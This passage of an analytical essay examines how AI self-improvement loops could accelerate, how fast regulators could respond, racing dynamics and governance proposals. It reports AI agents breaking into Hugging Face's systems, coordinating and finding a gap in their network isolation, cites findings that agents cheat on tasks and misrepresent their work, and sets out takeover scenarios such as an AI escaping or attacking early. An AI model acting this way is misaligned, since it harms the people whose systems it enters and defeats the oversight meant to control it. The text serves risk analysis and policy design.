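The three factors start to affect one another once AI does some of the work behind them. The yearly product leaves out these effects and simply extends each factor's trend. Copies do software research that makes each copy cheaper to run, and this loop speeds up on its own only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Cheaper and better AI also brings in customers, whose payments buy more chips. Some copies can help design better chips, which run more copies, faster copies or larger models.

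Sotala's blog post on disjunctive scenarios describes how a hardware overhang could help start a speed explosion, which could contribute to an intelligence explosion. The intelligence explosion would in turn speed up hardware design. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought add that a later loop can revive an earlier one. If software research has exhausted the gains possible on existing chips, a new chip design allows further gains from programs written for it.

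This kind of feedback is older than AI, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Chan and colleagues think the difference with AI is how much of the work the machines do. As AI does a growing share of research, each software advance speeds up more of the process that leads to the next one.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives two reasons the loop may still fail: an AI can get better at general tasks without getting better at the particular research that holds development back, and more research doesn't always lead to better systems.

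Whether better software leads to more chips is especially uncertain. If the price of AI work falls to a fifth and people use three times as much of it, the seller's revenue drops by 40%. If they use ten times as much, revenue doubles. Genewein and colleagues expect the work that today's AIs can do to become a commodity, with interchangeable suppliers. Competition would then hold prices down, and the savings would go to customers instead of paying for the suppliers' next data centres. In computer security, however, cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use far more of it.

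Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop's strength by multiplying the strengths of its links, so a loop can also be weak when every link looks strong. If a loop has four links, and a 1% rise at each point leads to a 0.9% rise at the next, the loop's strength is 0.9^4, or about 0.66. If any link has no effect, the loop has no effect either.

They conclude that AI research had not reached a self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026. That would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived. The 9% is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, one of the weaker kinds of evidence in this debate, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

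### Loops that explode only together

The strengths of separate loops add up. Suppose each doubling of research effort eventually leads to 0.4 doublings of software efficiency, 0.4 doublings of computing per dollar and 0.3 doublings of spending on chips. None of these alone would sustain an acceleration. But the number of copies a company can run depends on all three multiplied together, so their doublings add up to 1.1. If copies do all the research, one doubling of effort leads to 1.1 more, then 1.21, then 1.33. Without the extra spending, the sequence would be 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, and progress would slow.

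*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition of this kind for a whole economy. Its model adds two loops outside the AI industry to those in the Forethought report, which Tom Davidson also worked on. In the technological loop, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and in the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, in the strict mathematical sense, if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

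Whether the condition holds depends on the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field, and the share of tasks AI performs in each sector. With the paper's estimates for the first two, automating only 13% of tasks in every sector would meet it. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research matters several times as much as automating one in making final goods. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

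The low threshold of 13% comes largely from an assumption about how tasks combine. If AI does 13% of the tasks in a business whose only input is labour, and the business runs a million times as many AI workers on those tasks, the model's formula raises output by a factor of 1,000,000^0.13, or about 6. Under Amdahl's law, the limit is 1/0.87, or about 1.15. In the model, a huge surplus of one kind of work can partly substitute for another kind. But extra cooks can't make up for a missing waiter, so 13% is probably far too low for much of the economy.

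Davidson, Halperin and colleagues believe such bottlenecks matter, although automation could still overcome them if it spread quickly enough. Even after crossing the threshold, an economy only just past it might take many decades to get anywhere near the infinite point.

The principle that loops add up is more reliable than the 13% figure because it doesn't depend on a particular formula for how tasks combine. It also means that tests of the software loop alone can't rule out an explosion. An r of 0.8 would be reassuring if the number and quality of chips stayed fixed, but much less so if AI were also improving the chips and paying for more of them.

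The same thing can happen across companies. The 2026 paper *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several research organisations and finds that shared improvements can make the whole industry self-amplifying even when no single company is. Suppose each advance at one company leads to 0.6 further advances there and, once others learn of it, 0.3 at each of two competitors. The total is 1.2, which is above the 1 needed for self-amplification, but progress would slow at a company that kept its discoveries to itself.

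### Do three routes mean three times the risk?

When the routes feed one another, each is more likely to reach a dangerous level. This doesn't mean the total risk is the sum of the routes' separate risks, because several routes may lead to the same event.

A risk model is *conjunctive* if the disaster needs several conditions to hold at once, and *disjunctive* if any one of several conditions is enough. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a disaster is at most as likely as its least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and at least as likely as its most likely condition in a disjunctive model. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's model of existential risk from power-seeking AI is conjunctive.

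Sotala took the disjunctive view in his reply to critics who saw AI risk as one long chain of events. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* adds more alternatives to the usual story, in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world:

- An AI may not need superintelligence if it has a *crucial capability*, such as skill at hacking, at making biological weapons or at manipulating people.
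- It may not need to escape. Its owners might release it for profit, or follow its advice so consistently that it is in control anyway.
- It may not even need good odds. An AI that expects a rival to act first might attack early, fail to take over, and still kill hundreds of millions of people.

He develops these alternatives in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. They are a good answer to the criticism, but he doesn't estimate how likely each one is. We would need those estimates, and we would need to know how far the possibilities overlap, to work out how likely it is that at least one will happen.

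Suppose, for illustration, that each route has a 10% chance of making some AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. If all three depend wholly on one shared cause, either all three do so or none does, and the chance is 10%.

| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
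| They never succeed together | 30% |
| They are independent | 27% |
| A shared cause supplies 5 of each route's 10 percentage points | 19% |
| They depend wholly on one shared cause | 10% |

The first row, three times the risk, is the highest possible total, and it would apply only if the routes excluded one another. But they have a lot in common. Each becomes far more dangerous once somebody has built an AI that can do most intellectual work. They use the same chips, so a shortage would hold back all of them. A harmful goal in the weights that copies share would also be present in a faster version and might survive in a successor. The same few companies decide how carefully to test and guard their models.

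However, the routes are partly independent. Many mediocre copies could commit fraud or break into computers on a huge scale without a software explosion or faster chips, and software progress could fade while chips kept improving. For real AI, the routes therefore fall somewhere between full dependence and independence, but nobody has measured where.

The loop estimates from Forethought show the same overlap. Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating on its own, and the chip-technology loop 65%. If these chances were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one loop accelerates, before counting cases in which the two succeed only together. Their estimate for the pair is lower, at about 75%, and rises to 90% once chip production is included. They evidently think many of the conditions that would stop one loop would also stop the other.

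Someone who estimates the risk from each route can also count the same risk twice. Suppose they give the digital copies route a 10% chance, mostly because a software breakthrough might make copies cheap to run. Most of that 10% is already part of their estimate for the software route.

### Drawing the routes as a fault tree

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power use *fault trees* to analyze failures that have both alternative and joint causes. They start from the disaster and work backwards. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies this method to the risk from superintelligence, combining the ways an AI could become dangerous with the failure of the measures meant to prevent harm.

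In a much simpler tree, an OR gate joins hardware, software and copies, and an AND gate joins the result to two more conditions: the AI works towards something harmful, and the safeguards fail. If each route has a 10% chance, each of the two conditions has a 50% chance, and the routes are independent, the total probability is 0.27 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 7%. If the routes depend wholly on a shared cause, it is 2.5%. All these figures are invented, but the structure shows how Sotala and his critics can both be partly right, because the routes are alternatives and each still needs the other two conditions.

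Engineers also look for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the disaster. This tree has three, each combining one route, a harmful aim and failed safeguards. Blocking the software route removes one set and leaves two, as Sotala warned. A safeguard that worked against every route would remove all three, but few are that general. Limiting the number of copies, for example, does not limit speed, so a realistic tree would need separate safeguards on each branch.

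According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for setting priorities or deciding how much risk to accept. A tree doesn't solve this by itself, because someone still has to estimate the probabilities, and there are no past AI takeovers to learn from, as there are with pump failures.

Long lists of scenarios make probability estimates worse, because people hesitate to give any scenario a probability of zero and so the total grows as they split the future into more scenarios. At its finest level of detail, Sotala's summary table lists two levels of strategic advantage, nine sources of capability, nine ways for an AI to gain autonomy and two options for the number of AIs. That makes 324 combinations. If someone gave each a chance of only 0.1% and treated them as independent, the chance of at least one would be about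 28%, mostly because the list is so long.

Conjunctive models, which multiply the probabilities of all the required steps, have the opposite weakness. A critic who divides a story into ten steps and gives each an 80% chance gets a total of only 11%, and could lower it further by adding steps. One way to limit both errors is to estimate the probability of the shared conditions first, then the chance that at least one route succeeds if they hold, and then divide that chance among the scenarios. Adding a scenario would then change the shares without automatically raising the total.

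## How much time does each route leave for a response?

The digital copies route leaves the least time, because copies can start running on existing chips. The hardware route leaves the most, because somebody has to make the chips first. The software route falls in between, and estimates for it vary the most. For each route, the delay depends mainly on its slowest necessary step.

### The slowest necessary step

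The shortest of these times, five minutes, is also the least certain because it is a conjecture. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky contrasts our ancestors' brains, which grew about fivefold in five million years, with an AI that expands onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. This speed is plausible if the machines are already available, since starting a copy means little more than loading the weights into memory. Chan and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues base the other durations on present practice.

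| Step | Time | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Starting copies on chips already in place | Minutes (conjecture) | Copies |
| Putting a software improvement to work in AI research | Almost none | Software |
| Improving a model after its main training | Much less than 3 months | Software |
| Training a new leading model | 3 months or more | Software |
| Starting to print a finished chip design | Weeks | Hardware |
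| Printing as many new chips as already exist | About 12 months | Hardware |
| Building a chip factory | Years | Hardware |

The time for a new chip starts after the design is finished. The chips for one very large training run could be ready in under 12 months if developers gave that run a larger share of production.

Davidson and colleagues point out that a feedback loop can be sudden only if each round is short and brings a large gain. Copying has almost no delay, but once a company has filled its chips with copies, it gains nothing more until somebody improves the software or buys more chips.

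The delays can also change. Anyone in a hurry would use up the quickest gains first and then try to shorten the slow steps, for instance by inventing faster ways to build factories. Davidson and colleagues say the whole changeover from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take anywhere from months to decades.

The time left to respond also depends on when somebody notices the danger. Outsiders can watch a factory being built for years, but they can't see a new training method inside a company. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside knowing.

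### If a response takes 17 months

Suppose a regulator needs 17 months to get from the first warning to a working rule. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, it doubles about 3.8 times in that period, so the software is about 14 times better by the time the rule is working. On the accelerating path that Chan and colleagues calculate for fully automated research, quality doubles nine times in about the same period, making the software about 500 times better.

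A job that needed 1,000 chips at the start needs about 70 at the end of the steady path and two at the end of the accelerating one. A rule that applied only to jobs on 1,000 chips or more would no longer cover it at the end of either path.

The next table adds the slowing path, on which each doubling takes longer than the last.

| Time needed to respond | Slowing path | Steady path | Accelerating path |
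|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 months | 3.3 times better | 3.7 times | 4.6 times |
| 15 months | 6 times | 10 times | About 60 times |
| 17 months | 7 times | 14 times | About 500 times |

A regulator that responds in half the time faces nearly the same software on all three paths. On the accelerating path, most of the damage comes in the last few weeks, since the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. But at 8.5 months the regulator would have trouble telling which path it was on, so it would have to hurry before it had good evidence of the need.

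The figure of 500 is sensitive to the values of λ and β. If both are halved, r stays the same, but the gain over 17 months is only about 28 times.

Hardware growth is easier to keep up with. If the world's stock of AI computing keeps doubling every seven months, it grows a little more than fivefold in 17 months. A 17-month response to digital copies on existing chips is useless unless it begins well before the copies start running.

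#### Why institutions can't simply hurry

AI would speed up technology much more than it would speed up people, who still have to sleep, learn and talk to one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls this problem "asymmetric acceleration". If everything in history, including people, had moved ten times as fast, events would have taken the same course in a tenth of the time. But for people who don't speed up, living through ten times as much technological change would be like being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

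They apply this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 standoff in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. At ten times the speed, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different course "filled with far more risks".

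Fixed schedules add to the delay. In 2020 the American drug regulator, the FDA, held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice for such meetings may partly explain the gap. A legislature could easily shorten a notice period, but no change in the rules would make it safe to decide about nuclear war in 20 minutes.

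### Will one project pull away?

The time available also depends on whether one developer can suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

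Yudkowsky pictured a small team that finds some deep insights and builds an AI able to improve itself. *Hard Takeoff* argues that such a process should either die out quickly or keep accelerating. Steady progress at a pace comfortable for humans would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. He also thought a slow AI could speed up suddenly. Suppose an AI needs 50 years to make the improvements it has planned, and it then takes over or rents 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times as fast, the 50 years shrink to five, and every later improvement also runs on the larger machine.

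Hanson replied that economies are full of things that improve one another, and usually grow at a steady exponential rate. He could find only three sudden and lasting jumps in the growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains from each had spread more evenly than those from the one before, because people had become better at sharing and copying innovations. He argued that no sensible investor would believe the plan of UberTool, an imaginary company that would improve its own tools in secret until it could take over most industries. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this in the 1960s. His team built early versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never became radically more productive, even at making tools.

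Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If a tool becomes 50% better and accounts for 5% of a team's performance, the team improves by 2.5%. If the tool accounts for half, the team improves by 25%, which may be enough to find the next improvement. Engelbart could make it easier to copy and paste a sentence, but he couldn't improve the brain that thought of it, whereas an AI that does the thinking could improve itself.

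They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that economists had tested in many settings, whereas Yudkowsky's ideas rested on a few events, such as the rise of human intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that economists had only studied growth produced by human brains, so their models didn't cover what happens when the brains themselves improve. Both points are fair, so neither man had good evidence for a confident forecast.

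#### How fast is fast?

Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean a takeover within about a week. Yudkowsky said that his argument would still hold if the process took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping such a project secret for two years would be difficult, but "hardly unheard-of". This exchange may matter more than the disagreement about curves, because a two-year takeoff leaves much less time for a response if it happens in secret.

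A reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* made a good objection to the claim that AI would skip the human timescale. People do all the early work of improving an AI, so its progress starts at a human pace. The accelerating path in the table, for example, starts from today's rate of progress and takes more than a year to become ten times as fast, even though the loop is strong enough to run away.

#### What later events have settled

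Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations of human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the later history of the debate, notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. This counts against Hanson's scenario but not against his argument about how gains spread, which applies to any kind of AI.

Yudkowsky's prediction about a small team has fared no better. Leading models come from companies with enormous clusters of chips, and past gains in efficiency have come largely from many small changes, as Hanson expected. Hanson also thought that having a lot of knowledge would matter more than clever design, and today's models learn from vast collections of text. But Yudkowsky was right that intelligence would depend on the ability to learn. He had dismissed Cyc, a project Hanson admired, which tried to give a computer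 common sense by having people enter facts by hand.

The evidence on leads is closer to the view of Hanson, who doubted that the leading emulation project could be much more than a year ahead. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four months. If software quality doubles steadily every 4.5 months, a four-month lead makes the leader's software 1.9 times as good as the follower's. Near the end of the accelerating path, the same lead would make the leader's software about 25 times as good, even if the follower followed the same path four months later. This is why Ord expects self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

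No event has yet tested the main disagreement, which is about an AI that does all of its own research. The acceleration measured at Anthropic in 2026 happened while people still led most of the work, so it could fit either man's view.

Paul Christiano has since succeeded Hanson as the advocate of a gradual takeoff, but after METR's report he warned that AI might take over within a year. "Gradual" here means without a sudden leap, so a gradual takeoff can still end before a regulator on a 17-month schedule finishes its work.

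### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising inflated claims about AI, think the important changes will take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and getting them widely adopted. A better model can appear suddenly, but a hospital that wants to use it must test it, train its staff, change its routines and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

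Electricity followed this pattern. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they rearranged their buildings around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where errors are dangerous. AI also has to learn some tasks from real-world experience, and nobody can collect that experience quickly if each mistake could kill someone. This is why self-driving cars took many years to get from impressive demonstrations to regular service.

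Chan and colleagues cite a later paper co-written by Narayanan and Kapoor, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), as part of their evidence that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. People need to check the work of unreliable agents, which slows adoption even after the agents have become very capable.

This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and factories but weaker for AI research, because a developer can use a new model in its own laboratory before anyone else has it. The developer needs no customers or outside approval, most of the work is digital, and it can often measure success automatically. It also has better data on its own work than anyone else. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, invention can speed up while adoption elsewhere barely changes.

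Some delays remain even if this reply is right. A laboratory still needs chips for its experiments, and an AI that excels at AI research doesn't automatically have a cure for cancer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, to speed up much less. Chan and colleagues also accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, obtaining special materials and regulation take time.

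However, an AI may cause harm even if nobody adopts it. Nobody at Hugging Face had chosen to use the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026. Slow adoption gives society more time to adapt to changes in work and public services, but little protection against an attack from inside a developer's network.

### Slow is not the same as safe

Decades of gradual change could also end badly if businesses and governments keep handing work to machines. Sotala explains that they would continue because each step makes sense to whoever takes it. They first use simple programs to automate routine tasks. The remaining tasks need flexibility, so they make up a growing share of costs, and the reward for building a more general AI increases.

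Suppose an organisation hands a tenth of its remaining human decisions to machines every year. People make 90% of the decisions after one year, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. No single year's change is large enough to cause alarm, and by the end few employees remember how to do the work themselves. Chan and colleagues see this danger in AI research too, where people who are less involved may lose both the chance to notice problems and the skill to fix them.

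Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, institutions have less reason to treat people well, even if the laws stay the same and no AI tries to seize power. The changes also strengthen one another. For example, companies that have replaced most of their workers can spend some of the profits lobbying for laws that make further replacements easier.

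The main objection is that slow change gives people time to respond. Voters can elect a different government, courts can step in, and companies can rehire people if machines do badly. This is an advantage over a 17-month takeoff. But these responses work only while people have enough influence to make them, and on this account they gradually lose that influence. Warning signs also help less when every stage of the handover makes products cheaper and services better, because most people will welcome it.

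A slow start also doesn't rule out a rapid rise later. Sotala points out that an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power might then find a way to make itself far more capable. Unlike Yudkowsky's AI, which starts in a basement, it would already control much of society when its rapid rise began.

### Fast attacks and slow defences

The same speed is more dangerous in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues contrast computer security with biology. An AI can find a security flaw and another AI can write the repair, so attack and defence could both speed up. AI could also help design both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

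If attackers find a new software flaw every ten days and defenders take ten days to fix each one, an average of one flaw is open to attack at any time. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast, attackers find a new flaw every day and defenders fix each one in a day, so the average is still one.

Now suppose the defenders also need 30 days to install each repair, and AI does not shorten that time. With AI, each flaw stays open for 31 days instead of 40, but ten times as many appear, so the average number of open flaws rises from 4 to 31. For viruses, suppose attackers need ten months to design each one, and defenders need ten months to design a vaccine and twelve more to test, make and distribute it.

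| Threat | Average number without a working defence, before AI | After AI makes finding or design work 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, with instant installation | 1 | 1 |
| Software flaws, with 30 days to install repairs | 4 | 31 |
| Viruses, with 12 months to test, make and give vaccines | 2.2 | 13 |

The defence against any single threat arrives sooner than before in every row, but society is worse off in the last two rows because the number of threats grows faster than the defences speed up. These numbers are invented, and the last row probably overstates how fast attackers could work, since making a dangerous virus also takes slow laboratory work.

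The middle row shows that computer security can have the same problem. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that human procedures can slow defenders even there. A company whose managers must approve each repair gets little benefit from an AI that writes one in minutes. If the company also automates installation, it risks a faulty repair shutting down its own systems.

The order of events also matters. An AI that can help design a pathogen is more dangerous if it arrives before developers know how to prevent its misuse than if it arrives a year after. Ord fears that self-improvement will generally bring dangerous capabilities before the safeguards against them, because it speeds up the creation of new capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, careful discussion inside companies or public understanding. It would also make each new model a bigger jump from the last, so people would have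 fewer chances to learn from a moderately powerful AI's mistakes before they had to deal with a much more powerful one.

AI might also help people respond, by speeding up safety research or advising governments. It might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time to react. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, but they think good decisions will still be limited by how fast people think and institutions act. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so Chan and colleagues argue that work on the slowest ones has to begin before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

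## Can developers and governments hold each route back?

The hardware route is the easiest to hold back, because chips and data centres are hard to hide. Developers and governments can also limit digital copies, as long as the owners of the machines running them cooperate. Software self-improvement is the hardest to restrain, because a company can make large gains using chips it already owns, without telling anyone. On every route, a developer that slows down has to worry about rivals that keep going.

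### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can push developers into risks they would all prefer to avoid. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

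A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger µ means the result depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

Suppose five teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1, don't know their own capability or anyone else's. If they all choose full safety, each has a 20% chance of winning and there is no disaster. But a team that lowers its safety to 0.9 while the others stay at 1 raises its chance of winning to 25%. Even with a 10% risk of disaster, its chance of building a successful AI rises from 20% to 22.5%. The others have the same reason to cut safety, so the teams undercut one another until safety falls to µ/(en), which is 0.4 here. Below that, a team would lose more from the extra risk than it would gain from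 the extra speed.

Each team still has a 20% chance of finishing first, but the chance of a disaster is now 60%. Each team's chance of success has fallen from 20% to 8%, so the race has left all of them worse off.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
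| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk, and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge of rivals' capabilities. When all the capabilities are public, the smaller the leader's lead, the less safety it chooses. Suppose it is ahead by 0.3 and e = 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own to just under 0.2, which would give the runner-up almost a 20% chance of success instead of none. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3, where the runner-up could catch up only by dropping every precaution.

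However, extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because at least one of the five is likely to be skilled enough to win without skimping on safety. When µ and e are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can also be safer than teams that know only their own.

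The model leaves out too much for its percentages to serve as forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues mention that real teams may dislike some rivals more than others and may be unsure how safe their own AI is. The model also has only one finish line, so nobody can learn from a small accident before the large one. It has no government to punish a reckless team, and safety never helps a team win, although in practice customers may avoid an unreliable AI.

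The result about knowledge also applies only to knowledge of capability. Knowing that rivals are taking precautions could have the opposite effect, by making it easier for a developer to take them too. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A regulator could publish what companies do about safety and keep their technical progress confidential, though Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to trust one another.

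### Limiting chips and data centres

Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. Governments can therefore track chip sales, refuse export licences and send inspectors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants American controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under export controls alone, a company that can't import chips could still rent them abroad.

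Chan and colleagues recommend closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research. They want governments, developers and data centre operators to prepare ways of pausing particular research jobs. This would be much less disruptive than switching off a whole data centre, which might also be serving hospitals and banks. But the operator would have to know which jobs were research, and customers have little reason to tell them.

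A fixed limit on computing power also weakens every year, because the same work needs fewer chips. Amodei therefore prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. Under his proposal, the law would block a company from training or deploying models above a set level of capability unless it had made matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the levels. The disadvantage is that inspectors can only predict a model's capabilities before training starts, whereas they can already count the chips.

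### Seeing inside software research

According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify what companies have to measure. They suggest that companies report:

- the share of research contributions that come from AI, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient;
- how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers;
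- who decides to give an AI a larger role in research, how people supervise it, and what has gone wrong.

The spending figures would help outsiders estimate r, the returns to research effort, and so judge whether a software loop is likely to speed up or fade. The estimate matters because an accelerating path looks much like a slowing one in its early months.

Companies can make such figures look better or worse than they are, so someone has to check them. Chan and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator, which has resident inspectors at power plants, and the agency that supervises national banks. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei's plan lets the evaluators publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and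 security. This is better than a company reporting on itself, but such restrictions can still remove a lot, as METR's heavily redacted assessment shows.

Amodei also proposes a speed limit. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

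The arithmetic supports his complaint. If AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as Häggström supposes, a 14-day wait for each would add 12 weeks in total, and a 90-day wait about a year and a half. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. A developer could also avoid the wait by improving a model in many small steps, none large enough to count as "much more capable". But a 90-day wait would at least give evaluators time to test each model before it helped to build another.

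OpenAI would instead limit the result of the research. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety measures improved. OpenAI suggests setting thresholds using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones.

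This has the advantage of covering any improvement in prediction, whether from chips or software. However, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't measure how fast a model runs or how many copies of it there are.

### Counting copies

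The owner of a data centre can measure how many tokens its machines produce, which sets an upper limit on how much work the copies do. At the estimated half a million tokens for a researcher's day, a limit of 1 million AI researchers would allow 5 × 10^11 tokens a day for research, a twentieth of what Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI can produce.

The company would use the other 95% of its machines to serve customers, but could switch them to research within minutes. An annual inspection would miss such a switch, so a limit on copies needs continuous measurement. The limit also needs regular revision, because an improved model can do more with the same number of tokens.

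Counting copies doesn't reveal what they are doing, either. OpenAI itself had launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it still took time to discover that they were working together. Chan and colleagues suggest running some automated research systems on isolated networks, so that they can't send their weights elsewhere or act on the outside world. This works only if the isolation has no gaps, and OpenAI's agents found a gap in theirs.

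Developers can't limit the number of copies of a model that anyone can download. They can't count the copies, and only the owners of the machines know what is running. The limit has to come from restricting access to large numbers of chips or from not publishing the weights.

### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

A common objection to a pause is that it would create a hardware overhang. If developers stop training new models but keep buying chips, they will have far more computing power when they start again. Progress that would have taken years could then arrive in a single training run.

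The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts and what continues during it. The table assumes that the total capacity of AI chips doubles every seven months and algorithms improve threefold a year, as they have recently.

| Length of pause | Growth in computing power | Growth if software research also continues |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.15-fold | 1.3-fold |
| One year | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
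| Two years | 11-fold | 97-fold |

As a rule of thumb, a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute. A two-year pause could let enough effective compute build up for about two-thirds of such a jump, while a six-week pause would add almost nothing.

One reply is that even after the jump, AI would be no further ahead than if nobody had paused, and people would have had two more years to prepare. But they would also have missed the models in between, losing the chance to find dangerous flaws while the models were still fairly weak.

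A long pause in training might also slow chip buying. Developers buy chips partly because they expect new models to earn money, so new data centres would be harder to finance. But existing models would still have customers, and the chips freed from training could run more copies of them. A pause therefore holds back the software route more than the copies route.

The best reply is that a pause doesn't have to end all at once. If computing power grows elevenfold during a two-year pause, a regulator could let the largest training runs double every four months afterward, which would spread the increase over about 14 months. The rule would have to hold when companies most wanted to break it, because chips that had cost them billions would be sitting idle. Amodei prefers a system of checkpoints, at which a developer has to show that a model is safe before going further. This partly avoids the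 problem because it sets no date on which all limits end.

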